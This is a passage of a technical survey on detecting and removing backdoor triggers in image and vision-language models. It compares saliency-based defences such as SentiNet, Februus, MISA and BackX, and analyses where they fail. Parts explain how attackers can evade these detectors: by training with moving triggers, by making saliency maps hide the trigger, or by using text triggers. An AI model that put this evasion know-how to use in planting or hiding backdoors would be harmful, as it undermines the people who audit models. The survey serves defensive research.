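The road-sign result is the most relevant to ordinary backdoors, because the road-sign attack is the only one of these in which the attacker poisoned the training data with a pattern chosen in advance. The other patterns were optimised against the network, which probably makes them unusually strong, and Chou and colleagues say that SentiNet works better against stronger attacks.

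Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. If one picture in 10,000 contains a trigger, a rate of 4.8% means about 480 false alarms for every attack, and the face model's rate of 0.25% means about 25.

### Why the road signs were harder

Chou and colleagues think the result was weaker for the road-sign model because its saliency map was coarser. A Grad-CAM map can only be as fine as the layer it is computed from, which had 12 × 12 cells in the road-sign model and 16 × 16 in the face model. Each cell therefore covered 0.7% of the image in the road-sign model, compared with 0.4% in the face model.

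A coarse region around the flower is likely to include part of the stop sign, since the flower was just below the word "stop". When SentiNet pastes that region onto another sign, the resulting image contains both the flower and a piece of a stop sign, which may favor different labels. The larger region also hides more of the test image, which lowers the model's confidence in the control. Both effects move an attack towards the clean side of the curve.

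The same problem could explain the false alarms. The region from a clean stop sign may be large enough to turn other road signs into stop signs when SentiNet pastes it over them. In the plot of the results, clean and malicious pictures were scattered, with some of each on the wrong side of the curve, whereas the face model's results formed two separate groups.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the road-sign test also used a different kind of network, a different trigger and fewer images. Later work suggests that Grad-CAM is a weak point. A similar detector described in *MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021) caught 70.7% of attacks on one road-sign model with Grad-CAM and 100% with its usual method. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) found SentiNet ineffective against optimised triggers that Grad-CAM could not locate accurately.

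### Does SentiNet need a fixed position?

SentiNet doesn't require the trigger to be in the same place in every image, because it tests each suspicious image separately. It pastes the salient region from that image into the test images at the same position.

Because the region keeps its coordinates, SentiNet should also catch a trigger that works only in the place where it was during training.

Chou and colleagues did not test SentiNet on a backdoor whose trigger appears in different parts of the image. The toaster patches were in random positions, and SentiNet caught 98.5% of them, but the toaster model had no backdoor. The face trigger was always in the bottom right corner, and the flower was always in about the same place on pictures cropped to the sign.

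MISA, a detector by Kiourti and colleagues, includes a pasting step similar to SentiNet's. It uses a different method to measure each pixel's contribution and first checks whether the resulting map looks unusual compared with maps of clean images. If it does, MISA cuts out the pixels whose contribution is more than two standard deviations above the mean and pastes them onto 100 clean images. It reports a trigger if at least half of these images change to the suspicious label. If it finds no trigger in the pixels, it repeats the procedure on the network's inner layers.

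In 33 of the backdoored models, the attacker varied the trigger's shape and colour and placed it in any of nine positions. MISA caught 98.7% of the attacks on these models, with false alarms on 13.8% of clean images. On 376 models whose trigger didn't vary, it caught 97%, with false alarms on 15.5%. Some of those 376 models had diffuse triggers, such as photo filters, which are harder to cut out, so the comparison doesn't show that moving triggers are easier to catch.

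Most of the false alarms came from the inner layers. MISA caught 96.4% of the attacks with varying triggers and flagged 4.5% of clean images when it used only the pixels, which is closer to what SentiNet does. So a pasting test can work well when the trigger moves between several positions, at least with a finer map than Grad-CAM's.

The trigger's position can also affect detection. Among the unvarying triggers, MISA's pixel test caught 93.0% at the bottom of the image and 89.3% at the top, but only 68.1% in the centre. A trigger in the centre is likely to overlap the object, which makes it harder to separate from ordinary features. In SentiNet's control, noise in the centre would also cover more of the object in each test image, which would lower the model's confidence even though the trigger is small.

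SentiNet needs a compact trigger that works on many pictures, though several later descriptions obscure this. Li and colleagues describe saliency defences as a search for regions shared across images. They showed that SentiNet's Grad-CAM maps marked the older triggers but not their own, and they judged SentiNet on those maps without running the pasting test.

The survey by Abbasi and colleagues describes the pasting correctly, but says that patch detectors work against "visible, fixed-location or reusable patches", although only reusability matters for SentiNet.

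SentiNet uses segmentation only to suggest which other classes are in the picture, and it cuts out the region marked by the Grad-CAM map. It could therefore still find a trigger with soft edges if the map marks it, although the overview by Guo and colleagues says that the trigger needs recognisable edges so that a segmentation algorithm can cut it out. Guo and colleagues and Chou and colleagues both state, correctly, that the trigger has to work on pictures of different classes. If it makes the classifier mistake only stop signs for speed-limit signs, pasting it onto 100 assorted road signs will change the predicted class of very few of them.

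### Large patterns, separate pieces and a slow search

Chou and colleagues describe several limits, the first of which is the size of the pattern. As a pattern grows, the noise that replaces it in the control hides more of each test image, and the confidence falls until the attack's results resemble those for the bus. In their tests with semi-transparent patches, patches covering more than 35% of the picture could fall on the clean side of the curve while still fooling the model 90% of the time. With the invented curve above, a region that lowered the confidence to 0.1 could fool the model on 99 of the 100 images without being flagged.

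It isn't obvious that a detector should flag such a pattern. Chou and colleagues point out that a large enough photograph of a real toaster also makes the model classify an image as a toaster. A filter that rejected every pattern of this size would reject many ordinary pictures.

A trigger made of several separate pieces may also go undetected, especially if it works only when all of them are present. If Grad-CAM missed one piece, pasting the rest onto other images would have no effect. The result with two toaster patches doesn't settle this, because either patch could fool the model alone. Chou and colleagues suggest a finer mapping method for this problem but did not test one.

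The pasting test has a more basic difficulty with patterns made for one particular image. It measures whether a region fools the model on other images, so it misses a pattern that works only on the image it was made for, and better saliency maps would not help. Chou and colleagues suggest examining the model's internal activations instead of just counting changed labels.

Chou and colleagues report that SentiNet takes about 2.5 seconds per image, with selective search taking about three quarters of that time. This delay is acceptable for face recognition at a door but too long for a moving car. Neural networks can segment an image in about 0.02 seconds, but an attacker can manipulate their output, so SentiNet uses selective search instead.

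They also tried to make patches that would fool the model without showing up in Grad-CAM. Hiding a patch weakened it, and the best compromise achieved both aims only about 10% of the time. But they tested this on an ordinary model. Someone who plants a backdoor also controls how the model learns to respond to the trigger, and so has more ways to hide it.

### Removing the region instead of testing it

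A detector can warn that an image may be unsafe to use, but a car approaching a junction still has to know what the sign means. Chou and colleagues mention that a defender could cover the suspicious region with the inert pattern and classify the rest of the image. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) presents a full system for removing the suspicious region before classification.

Februus repairs every incoming picture without determining whether it contains a trigger. It computes a Grad-CAM map for the model's predicted class, scales the map to run from 0 to 1, and removes the parts of the picture where the map exceeds a threshold. It then replaces the missing part with a plain box, fills the box with plausible image content, and gives the repaired picture to the model.

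The threshold determines how much of each picture Februus removes. Doan and colleagues chose it once for each task, removing as much as they could while losing less than two percentage points of accuracy on clean test images. They set it to 0.5 for Belgian road signs, 0.7 for faces and for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and 0.8 for German road signs.

Leaving the box empty reduced accuracy by as much as 10%, so Februus fills it using a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce content that two others cannot distinguish from real images. One of the two checks the whole picture, so that the new part fits the scene, and the other checks only the filled area, so that its details look real. All three learn from unlabelled pictures with grey boxes in random places, so training doesn't require the trigger.

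The main results are for models that the attacker could fool every time. The last two columns show accuracy on clean images.

| Task | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 100% | 0.25% | 90.79% | 90.18% |
| German road signs | 100% | 0.00% | 96.78% | 95.13% |
| Belgian road signs | 100% | 0.12% | 97.04% | 95.60% |
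| Faces | 100% | 0.00% | 91.86% | 91.79% |

Februus almost eliminated the attacks, and in most cases the model also predicted the correct label. For German road signs, the model correctly classified 96.64% of the trigger pictures that Februus had repaired.

That is better than the 95.13% for repaired clean pictures, and the Belgian signs show the same pattern. This is probably because Grad-CAM marks the trigger when there is one, so Februus removes something useless. On a clean sign, Grad-CAM marks the sign itself, so Februus repaints part of what the model needs to classify it. For both sets of signs, the number of errors on clean pictures rose by about half, though the loss in accuracy looks small.

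Larger triggers leave more of the picture to repaint, which can lower accuracy. When a Post-it note covered 25% of a German road sign picture, repair cut the attack's success rate to 1.93%, but accuracy fell to 80.61%. Accuracy began to fall when the trigger covered about 14% of the picture. Triggers in several pieces were less of a problem. On faces, repair cut their success rate from 100% to 0.32%.

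Februus had more difficulty with a partial backdoor, which is meant to work only on some classes. Doan and colleagues trained a face-recognition model in which the trigger was supposed to affect 50 of 170 people. The trigger worked on 97.95% of pictures of those people before repair and on 15.24% afterwards. It also worked on up to 17.7% of pictures of the people it wasn't supposed to affect.

A pasting test might also have trouble detecting this backdoor. If the clean test images showed all 170 people equally often, the trigger would change at most about 41 of 100 labels. That is below MISA's threshold of 50, so MISA would miss the trigger, although a curve like the one in the invented example would detect it. If the backdoor affected only one person and did not leak, pasting would change perhaps one label in 100, while Februus could still remove the trigger.

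Februus can do this because it needs the trigger to be salient only in the image being checked, not in a region common to many images. The trigger therefore doesn't have to work on other people's faces or appear in the same place twice. Doan and colleagues report that their method is insensitive to the trigger's position, but they support this with examples of successful removals and give no success rate for moved triggers.

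Februus is also much faster than SentiNet. It took 6 to 30 milliseconds per picture, well under the 100 milliseconds that Doan and colleagues give as an acceptable delay for a self-driving car. They report that SentiNet took 23.3 seconds on the face task, about nine times the delay that Chou and colleagues reported. Februus could therefore be anywhere from about 80 to 800 times as fast on that task.

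Februus is fast partly because it leaves out the pasting test, which is the only check on whether the salient region controls the model's output. A defender who runs Februus never learns that someone is attacking the model. If Grad-CAM marks the wrong region, Februus repaints that region and leaves the trigger in the picture.

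## Experiments on whether saliency maps find the trigger

Every saliency defence described so far fails if the map doesn't show the trigger. Someone who has downloaded a suspect model can't check whether it does, because they don't know what the trigger looks like or whether there is one. A researcher who plants a backdoor knows where the trigger is in every picture, and can compare the map with that location.

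### Seven methods on 36 backdoored models

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted backdoors in the ImageNet classifiers VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Half of their 36 models had one target class and responded to a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The other half had eight target classes each, with 20-pixel triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape. In each half, nine models had the trigger in the bottom right corner and nine had it in random places.

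The researchers compared seven methods. Four use gradients: plain gradients, guided backpropagation (which clips negative gradients, as NeuronInspect does), Grad-CAM, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. The other three change the picture and measure how the output responds. Occlusion slides a window across the picture, and feature ablation alters one block of a fixed grid at a time. LIME covers combinations of segments and fits a linear model that predicts the class probability from which segments are left visible. These three methods need only the model's output probabilities, so a customer without access to the network's internals could use them.

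To score a map, Lin and colleagues ran an edge detector on it and drew the smallest box around all the edges. They compared this box, B′, with the box around the real trigger, B, using intersection over union:

IOU = |B ∩ B′| / |B ∪ B′|

An IOU of 1 is a perfect match. They also repaired each triggered image by copying the original pixels back into B′. If x is the original image, y its true label, x̂ the repaired image and F the model, then

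recovering rate = share of images for which F(x̂) = y

recovering difference = average of ‖x − x̂‖₀ / ‖x‖₀

The bars with a subscript 0 count non-zero entries, so the recovering difference measures how many pixels are still wrong after the repair.

A method that marks too much of the picture scores better than it should on both repair measures. A box around the whole picture would restore the original exactly, giving a recovering difference of 0 and a recovering rate equal to the model's ordinary accuracy. Only the IOU penalises an oversized box. A defender has no clean original to copy from, so an oversized box makes their repair worse.

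The table averages the published results for the 18 models with one target class.

| Method | IOU | Recovering rate, 20-pixel trigger | 40-pixel trigger | 60-pixel trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.46 | 75% | 73% | 74% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 80% | 71% | 68% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 67% | 64% | 47% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 76% | 75% | 70% |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 82% | 45% | 48% |
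| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 80% | 72% | 61% |
| LIME | 0.43 | 94% | 84% | 67% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME reveals the entire trigger, but the results only partly support this. LIME had the best recovering rate for small and medium triggers, but plain gradients did better for the largest. LIME's average IOU of 0.43 was also lower than that of three gradient methods.

| Trigger type | LIME, IOU | LIME, recovering rate | Occlusion, IOU | Occlusion, recovering rate | Grad-CAM, IOU | Grad-CAM, recovering rate |
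|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 0.31 | 100% | 0.54 | 85% | 0.32 | 64% |
| Colour | 0.55 | 98% | 0.50 | 87% | 0.32 | 75% |
| Shape | 0.17 | 93% | 0.49 | 87% | 0.23 | 65% |

For the shape triggers, repairing LIME's box almost always restored the right label, although the box matched the trigger badly. If a box contains the whole trigger, an IOU of 0.17 means that the box is about six times as large. So LIME usually covered the trigger, but it also marked a lot of the surroundings. (Some of the shape results rest on very few images. For VGG-16 with randomly placed shapes, every recovering rate is a multiple of 25%, which suggests that only four stamped images had fooled the model.)

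The trigger's position affected some methods but not others. With the 60-pixel trigger, occlusion's recovering rate averaged 70% when the trigger was in the corner and 26% when it was placed randomly. Lin and colleagues attribute this drop to occlusion moving its window in fixed steps, which may not line up with a randomly placed trigger. For plain gradients, the rate rose from 64% in the corner to 84% in random places. A trigger that moves between images is therefore not always harder to find in a single map, though it makes comparing positions across maps unreliable.

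Grad-CAM, which SentiNet and Februus rely on, had the lowest IOU of the seven methods. Its map usually covered the whole trigger in ResNet-50, where the average recovering rate was above 88%. In VGG-16 and AlexNet, it marked only a small area inside the trigger, and the rest of the trigger was enough to keep the attack working. Even a good map may not be enough to remove the trigger. In one AlexNet example, the box was nearly perfect, but a few leftover trigger pixels still produced the wrong label.

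### BackX and its advice to defenders

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) built a stricter test, BackX, in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They argue that Lin and colleagues could not guarantee that the trigger alone had changed the model's prediction, and that comparing regions is too coarse to detect small differences between maps.

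BackX uses the same backdoored model throughout and a watermark trigger that works on almost every image, so that the trigger accounts for nearly all of the change in the prediction. It also works with individual pixels instead of boxes. Let S mark the k% most salient pixels, and let x̃ be the image with the trigger. The repaired image is

x̂ = x̃(1 − S) + xS

Yang and colleagues then check whether the attack still succeeds. They also measure trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels S* that the map found:

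recall = |S ∩ S*| / |S*|

When k equals the trigger's share of the picture, S and S* are the same size, so a method can't raise its recall by marking more of the picture. This removes the advantage LIME's large boxes had.

Another measure tracks the model's scores. For the target class it is

Δ = (f(x̂) − f(x)) / (f(x̃) − f(x))

where f is the class score. If the score is 2 on the clean image, 10 with the trigger and 4 after the repair, Δ is 0.25, meaning that a quarter of the trigger's effect is left. A matching measure shows how far the true class has recovered. All the methods were better at lowering the target class than at restoring the true one.

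BackX compares nine methods. Besides Grad-CAM and plain gradients, they include SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, and several variants of integrated gradients. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline image b, often plain black, and adds up the gradients on the way from b to x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

Integrated gradients helps with a trigger so strong that small changes to it no longer affect the score. Suppose the score is 2x for a pixel with brightness x up to 0.5, and stays at 1 for anything brighter. At x = 1 the gradient is 0, so a plain gradient map leaves the pixel blank. The average gradient between black and x = 1 is 1, so integrated gradients gives the pixel its full value of 1. But with a black baseline, a black pixel always gets 0, so a black sticker would vanish from the map.

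On CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet, the gradient and integration methods generally beat Grad-CAM. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10 and integration methods did best on GTSRB. The integration methods' results varied less between datasets. SmoothGrad was among the best at locating triggers. Guided Grad-CAM was much better than Grad-CAM on all three datasets.

In BackX, Yang and colleagues found that gradient methods located triggers better when the maps used absolute values, which keep the negative gradients. This is some evidence against the clipping in NeuronInspect, although they did not test NeuronInspect's own maps.

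Saliency maps did not find clearly visible triggers more easily than faint ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that a clear trigger is so easy to learn that the model hardly has to adjust its weights. Varying the share of poisoned training images between 0.1% and 10% also made little difference.

They advise defenders not to assume that an invisible trigger is harder to locate. They recommend making detailed maps from many altered copies of the image, despite the extra computation, and combining Grad-CAM with a finer map instead of using it alone. This agrees with the earlier experiment, where Guided Grad-CAM had the best IOU and Grad-CAM the worst.

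The benchmark leaves out LIME, which Yang and colleagues consider slow and unreliable, so it doesn't test the earlier result in LIME's favour. It also leaves out layer-wise relevance propagation, because that method breaks some of the mathematical rules they require. The other benchmark doesn't test this method either, though SpRAy and Heatmap Clustering both depend on it. An attacker can also train a model so that its saliency maps hide the trigger.

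### Looking for unusual maps

An inaccurate map may still be enough for a defender if the maps of triggered images look unusual. MISA, the detector from Kiourti and colleagues, uses this idea. It trains a one-class support vector machine (SVM) on the maps of clean images to learn a boundary around them. It then runs the pasting test only on images whose maps fall outside that boundary.

A setting called ν limits the share of clean maps that may fall outside the boundary during training. Kiourti and colleagues set it to 0.7 to catch difficult triggers, so the SVM flagged about 70% of clean images. The pasting test then reduced false alarms from 71.5% to 0.5% for handwritten digits and from 71.1% to 18.8% for German traffic signs.

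The pasting test accounts for most of the detection. When Kiourti and colleagues skipped the SVM on 23 traffic-sign models and ran the pasting test on every image, they caught 99.4% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 19.1%. With the SVM, they caught 97.8%, with a false-alarm rate of 12.7%. The saliency maps were still essential, since an SVM trained on the raw images flagged every clean image and missed between a third and more than half of the triggered ones.

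The quality of the saliency map limits both steps. Maps of the input pixels became less useful as triggers grew, and they worked badly for triggers that were in the centre of the image or split into scattered pieces.

| Trigger | Pixel maps, true positives | Pixel maps, false positives | Inner-layer maps, true positives | Inner-layer maps, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 pixels | 93.6% | 2.9% | 99.4% | 12.1% |
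| 5 × 5 pixels | 85.1% | 2.4% | 96.9% | 12.7% |
| 8 × 8 pixels | 74.3% | 2.2% | 94.0% | 13.1% |
| In the centre | 68.1% | 2.9% | 89.1% | 13.7% |
| Spread-out pieces | 67.8% | 1.6% | 97.6% | 13.4% |

Using inner layers helped in every row but caused more false alarms, and the defender has to pick the right layer. On the 23 traffic-sign models, layer 12 revealed 98.9% of the attacks, compared with 0.2% for layer 20.

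MISA's lower detection rate with Grad-CAM was measured on only one model, a traffic-sign classifier with a square trigger. The Grad-CAM version also lacked the SVM, so either change could have caused the drop. But MISA normally catches slightly more attacks without the SVM, so Grad-CAM's coarse map is the likelier cause.

### Other networks and chest X-rays

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) drew Grad-CAM maps for four networks in *SoK*, a large study of what makes backdoors succeed. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to 128 × 128 pixels and put a black square, 8% as wide as the picture, in the top left corner. When the square was present, the salient region moved to it in backdoored GoogLeNet, ResNet and VGG networks, but not in clean versions of the same networks.

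AlexNet's map covered the whole picture instead, but the backdoor also worked poorly in AlexNet. When Abad and colleagues retrained only the last layer, as they did for the other networks, the attack almost never succeeded. They had to retrain more of AlexNet, and even then the attack success rate usually stayed low. If the square had little influence, a Grad-CAM map that didn't single it out may have been correct.

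These VGG maps are compatible with Lin and colleagues' finding that Grad-CAM is weak on that network, because a map can move to the trigger and still cover only part of it. A person looking at such a map could still find the trigger, but a system that removes the salient region wouldn't remove enough of it. Abad and colleagues show example maps and don't count how often the maps were right.

Medical images are different because a doctor knows roughly where a disease should appear. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) used 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 diseases and put a tiny black trigger on 40% of the training images. In their example, the Grad-CAM map highlights the lungs on a clean X-ray but shifts towards the breastbone when the same X-ray has a trigger in the centre. A radiologist who saw a lung disease explained by the breastbone might well question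 the diagnosis.

The shift was sharper when Nwadike and colleagues drew the map from a middle layer. They explain that a few black pixels are a simple feature, which earlier layers may detect better. MISA also got better results from inner layers.

They acknowledge that they did not test a trigger placed where a doctor would expect disease. Comparing positions across patients could also cause false alarms, as with aligned faces, because chest X-rays show the body in much the same pose.

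### When the trigger depends on its surroundings

The benchmarks treat the trigger's pixels as the right answer. In *Xplain*, Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024) argue that this can be too simple, because a trigger may work only in combination with other parts of the picture. In their example, a trigger in the top right corner makes a model label a tree as a forest, but the same trigger has no effect in the bottom right corner. They report that existing methods still mark the trigger as important there.

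Part of the problem is that a saliency map gives each pixel a single number. Let a and b be 1 when two patches are present and 0 when they are absent. One model has the score ab, so it responds only to the pair. Another has the score 0.5a + 0.5b, so each patch has its own effect. With both patches present and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives each patch 0.5 in both models:

∫₀¹ t dt = 0.5 and ∫₀¹ 0.5 dt = 0.5

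The maps are identical, but removing one patch lowers the first score to 0 and the second only to 0.5.

Kumari and colleagues tested this difficulty by training a model on pictures with a harmless decoy patch and correct labels, and on pictures with both the decoy and a real trigger. With small patches, the decoy produced the attacker's label 0.02% of the time and the real trigger 98.35%. When a picture contained both, the four existing methods they tested gave too much weight to the decoy. In another model, two patches produced the attacker's label 2.42% and 3.39% of the time separately, and 98.94% of the time together.

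A decoy that always appears in one corner could also mislead a search for common salient regions, since it could show up in every saliency map without controlling the label.

Their argument about interactions is more convincing than their proposed solution, Xplain, a version of integrated gradients that adds noise and an extra copy of the baseline at each step. They report that Xplain handled the decoys correctly and related the trigger to its surroundings, but they support this with only a handful of example maps and don't count successes and failures. They also name the coefficient of determination as their measure of how strongly two features are related, but their formula divides the covariance, rather than the squared covariance, by the product of the variances.

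### Vision transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead divides the image into patches and combines information across them. Attention weights determine how much each patch's representation depends on each of the others. A map of these weights can replace Grad-CAM.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with convolutional networks. They used an attack in which the poisoned training images have correct labels and no visible trigger. For transformers, they multiplied the attention weights by the gradient of the class score, because attention alone doesn't distinguish between classes. For convolutional networks, they used Grad-CAM and a related method. They then covered the most salient spot with a black square the size of the trigger.

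| Network | Type | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| ResNet-18 | convolutional | 41.8% | 42.6% | 66.7% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% | 63.5% |
| ViT-Base | transformer | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| PatchConv | transformer | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.3% | 76.0% |
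| CaiT | transformer | 83.9% | 31.0% | 85.3% | 74.2% |

The black square stopped most of the attacks on the transformers but almost none of those on the convolutional networks. For the convolutional networks, it mostly covered useful parts of the image, which lowered their accuracy by 10 to 13 points.

Subramanya and colleagues see this as a difference between the two kinds of network. But other researchers had located triggers in convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, when the trigger was visible in the training images. The unusual attack and the different mapping methods may both have contributed to the gap. The defence also assumes the defender knows the trigger's approximate size.

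More recent work is less encouraging about attention. According to Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, two defences that look for outliers in attention maps work well only against patch triggers. To find out how transformers process triggers, they took pairs of images with and without the trigger and averaged the difference between their internal activations at each layer:

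r = average of (activations with trigger − activations without trigger)

This average, r, represents the trigger inside the network. Across 33 models, removing r from the weights cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Calculating r requires the trigger, so this isn't a detection method, but the result shows that r carries the backdoor.

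Karayalçin and colleagues could then follow the trigger through the network. In the early layers, information about a fixed patch stays at the patch's location. It reaches the part of the network that collects information for the final answer later, usually over two or three layers, and which layers depends on the attack. An attention map may therefore show the trigger in one layer but not in another.

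### Models that combine images and text

*Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway* (2026) directly measures attention to the trigger in models that list the objects in a picture and the relations between them, such as a person in front of a car. In OvSGTR, a model that can also handle relations it has not seen in training, the share of attention inside the trigger region rose from 0.17% to 7.7% over 1,000 images. That is a 45-fold increase, but more than 90% of the attention was still elsewhere. In another model, RelationFormer, the effect was clearer in the second-to-last layer, and the share fell slightly in the last layer.

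When a model also takes text as input, the trigger may be in the text instead of the image. *Assimilation Matters* describes a case in which the trigger is a nonsense word.

In *Assimilation Matters* (2025), the clean model's attention is mostly on a marker at the start of the text, while the backdoored model's is mostly on the nonsense word. A saliency map of the picture would reveal nothing about this backdoor.

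An accurate saliency map of the image could also miss most of what activates a backdoor when the trigger has both a visual and a written part. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on vision-language models, reports that these models consistently learn the written part first, although the visual part matters more in tasks that depend heavily on the picture.

Some newer detectors summarise attention in a few numbers instead of looking for a region. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes three. EntropyScan measures how evenly the model spreads its attention over the picture in each layer. TCAP measures how the model divides its attention among the picture, the user's text and the system's instructions. CleanSight uses the ratio of attention on the picture to attention on the text. All three compare their results with those from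 clean images, much as MISA does with its maps.

EntropyScan uses the entropy of the attention weights a:

H = −Σᵢ aᵢ ln aᵢ

If four patches receive weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94, no matter which patch has the 0.7. With equal weights, it is 1.39. A defender can therefore use entropy to detect that attention has become concentrated, even if the trigger moves from picture to picture, but not to determine which part of the picture to inspect.

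## Triggers that move, differ between images or have no location

A search for a common salient region can find a trigger only if the trigger covers the same pixels in enough images to stand out from ordinary objects. Simple arithmetic is enough to calculate how often a moving trigger covers the same pixels.

### How quickly a common region fades

A 3 × 3 pixel trigger fits into a 32 × 32 pixel image in 30 × 30 = 900 positions. It covers a given pixel away from the edges in 9 of them, or 1%. A trigger placed at random in each of 100 images will therefore cover that pixel about once, while a trigger in a fixed position will cover each of its pixels 100 times.

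Many moving triggers stay within a smaller area. In a square window n pixels wide, where n is at least 5, a 3 × 3 trigger has (n − 2)² positions, and it covers the pixels near the middle in 9 of them:

share of images in which the trigger covers a middle pixel = 9 / (n − 2)²

Ordinary objects add to the count. The last column of the table assumes that they make each pixel salient in 10% of images, independently of the trigger, and that the trigger is always salient.

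| Area in which the trigger moves | Positions | Images per 100 in which it covers the most-covered pixel | Images per 100 in which that pixel is salient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 (fixed) | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 × 5 | 9 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 × 6 | 16 | 56 | 61 |
| 8 × 8 | 36 | 25 | 33 |
| 10 × 15 | 104 | 9 | 18 |
| 32 × 32 (whole image) | 900 | 1 | 11 |

An ordinary pixel would score 10 on average, but among 1,024 pixels a few would reach about 20 by chance. A trigger that moves by up to five pixels in each direction, as in the 8 × 8 window, would still stand out. In the 10 × 15 window that Schulth and colleagues used for their traffic-sign stickers, a single pixel with a score of 18 would not be remarkable, though a defender might notice a whole patch of such pixels. If the trigger can go anywhere, the scores do not reveal it.

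The result depends on the trigger's size. The largest trigger in the NeuronInspect experiments was 14 × 14 pixels, which would cover the centre of a 32 × 32 image in 54% of random placements. But ordinary objects also tend to be in the centre, so a defender could easily attribute a salient region there to the way photographers frame their subjects.

### Does a backdoor work when its trigger moves?

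An attacker can exploit this weakness only if the backdoor works with the trigger in more than one place. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* reports a test of this on VGG-19 and ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with a 3 × 3 square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. When the researchers moved the square by only two or three pixels in the test images, the attack success rate fell from 100% to below 50%.

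Flipping the picture from left to right, which moves the trigger to the opposite corner, reduced the rate to about 1% on both networks. A flip also mirrors the trigger's pattern, but the small shifts changed only its position, so moving the trigger is enough to break this backdoor. Another attack in the same experiment, which used a symmetrical trigger that looks the same after a flip, still succeeded more than 95% of the time.

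The researchers also shrank each picture slightly and padded it back to full size at random. Shrinking it by two pixels left success rates of 22.7% and 14.9%. There are nine ways to place the smaller picture, and only one keeps the trigger in its corner, so a backdoor that needed the exact position would succeed about 11% of the time. Shrinking by four pixels allows 25 placements, and the success rate fell to about 1.5%. (Shrinking also blurs the trigger, so position isn't the only cause.)

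A static trigger is therefore easy to disrupt, and flipping every picture reduced the networks' accuracy by less than one percentage point. But an attacker can prevent the disruption by varying the trigger during training. When the researchers did this, the ordinary mislabelling attack succeeded 100% of the time, whether or not the pictures were flipped or shrunk. The attack with correct labels succeeded between 86.0% and 98.7% of the time.

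These experiments don't show whether a varied trigger needs more poisoned images, because they poisoned a large share of the data (25% of the training set for the ordinary attack). The traffic-sign experiments suggest that it doesn't have to, since the moving sticker worked every time even when only 2% of one class was poisoned.

Keeping the trigger in one place makes the attack less reliable, especially outside the laboratory. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) photographed printed CIFAR-10 pictures from near and far for *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, a shorter account of the same research. The model trained with a varied trigger gave the attacker's label for all the photographs, while the model trained with a static trigger failed. They tested only a handful of photographs, but the result is consistent with those for shifted triggers. An attacker who knows about searches for common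 regions therefore has little reason to keep the trigger in one place.

When transforming a picture stopped the static backdoor from working, the saliency map was mainly on the object, but it stayed on the trigger when the varied backdoor kept working. A defender who flips or crops the pictures before computing the maps could therefore erase the evidence of a static trigger.

The static backdoor was probably unusually sensitive to the trigger's position because the researchers randomly cropped each training picture before adding the trigger, so the trigger always appeared in exactly the same place. An attacker who only supplies poisoned pictures doesn't control this order. The model's owner may crop and flip the pictures afterwards, which would train the network to respond to the trigger in several places. The stored pictures would still have the trigger in one corner, so a defender could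 find a common region in the training set even though the finished backdoor tolerates movement.

In later work, the effect of moving a trigger varies with the task. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) found that a trigger on handwritten digits quickly lost its effect away from its original position, while CIFAR-10 models tolerated more movement. In object detection, *DETOUR* (2026) found that training with two trigger locations widened the area in which the backdoor worked, but only near those locations. In segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, *ConSeg* (2025) reports high success rates even for triggers far from their training position. *SFIBA* (2025) argues mathematically that a moved trigger no longer produces the target class, but these measurements contradict this as a general rule.

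A trigger's position can also affect how easily a model learns it. Abad and colleagues trained more than 11,000 backdoored models, most of them with a square trigger in one of the four corners or in the middle. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, small squares worked less well in the middle than in the corners, while squares 8% as wide as the picture worked about equally well everywhere. On TinyImageNet, triggers generally worked only in the middle. Abad and colleagues suggest this is because its objects are less often centred.

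Abad and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks sometimes use a feature's absolute position, even though they apply the same filters at every position, and that no trigger position is best for every dataset. They did not move triggers after training. A defender who searches only the corners could miss the place where the backdoor works best.

### A different position in each image

If the trigger moves widely, counting salient positions should fail, as the arithmetic shows. Clustering by Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which ignores where a pattern lies, should still work if most of the relevance is on the trigger. It found most of the moving traffic-sign stickers, except when very few images were poisoned. The pasting test should also work, because it tests each suspicious image separately.

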